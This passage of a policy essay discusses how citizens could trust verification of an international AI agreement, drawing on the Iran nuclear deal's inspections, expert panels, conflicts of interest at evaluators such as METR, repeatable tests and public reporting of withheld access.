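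Where terms have to stay confidential, selected legislators could read them on the public's behalf. Members of Congress were able to read the classified annex on verification, but not the Parchin arrangements. Such access is hard to arrange mainly because the secrets in an international agreement often belong to a rival. China would be no more willing than Iran was to let American senators read the terms of an inspection at a sensitive site. Negotiators would therefore have to agree at the start on who may read what. For example, they could let a few legislators in each country read how inspectors will work, but not the technical secrets inspectors might see. Those legislators would also need an adviser who understood the subject. Access might change few votes, but citizens could then ask a legislator they trusted whether the terms were adequate.

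Someone who can't judge the inspections herself might trust an expert more than a politician. In 2015 Congress had plenty of experts, but many of the most prominent ones had negotiated the deal or were campaigning for or against it. A standing panel could earn more trust if rival parties each chose some of its members before there was an agreement to defend. Legislators could ask it specific questions, such as how likely inspectors would be to find 5,000 undeclared chips within three months, and it could publish any dissent. If a hawkish member accepted the inspections, that would carry more weight with doubtful colleagues than praise from someone who had always wanted an agreement.

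Politicians could ruin such a panel by appointing loyalists or ignoring it when it disagreed with them. Even an honest panel would have to draw on a small field where many specialists know one another. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Friendships would give opponents an easy reason to dismiss a reassuring result, even though they do not prove bias. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter as well as access and expertise. The first team's friendships matter much less if a second team that distrusts it can repeat a test and get the same answer.

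Regular public reports would help people see whether an AI agreement was working once the initial debate had ended. The IAEA's quarterly reports gave European governments a reason to stay in the JCPOA in 2018, but Trump withdrew anyway because he objected to the limits themselves. Inspectors' findings can also look like a justification for an attack, as they did to many Iranians in June 2025.

Reports on an AI agreement would be more useful if they also listed any access inspectors requested but did not receive, any breaks in monitoring, and any exemptions. METR's table of evidence it could not discuss is a good model for reporting redactions. Most of the JCPOA's exemptions were so minor that few people would have noticed them if the participants had published them immediately.
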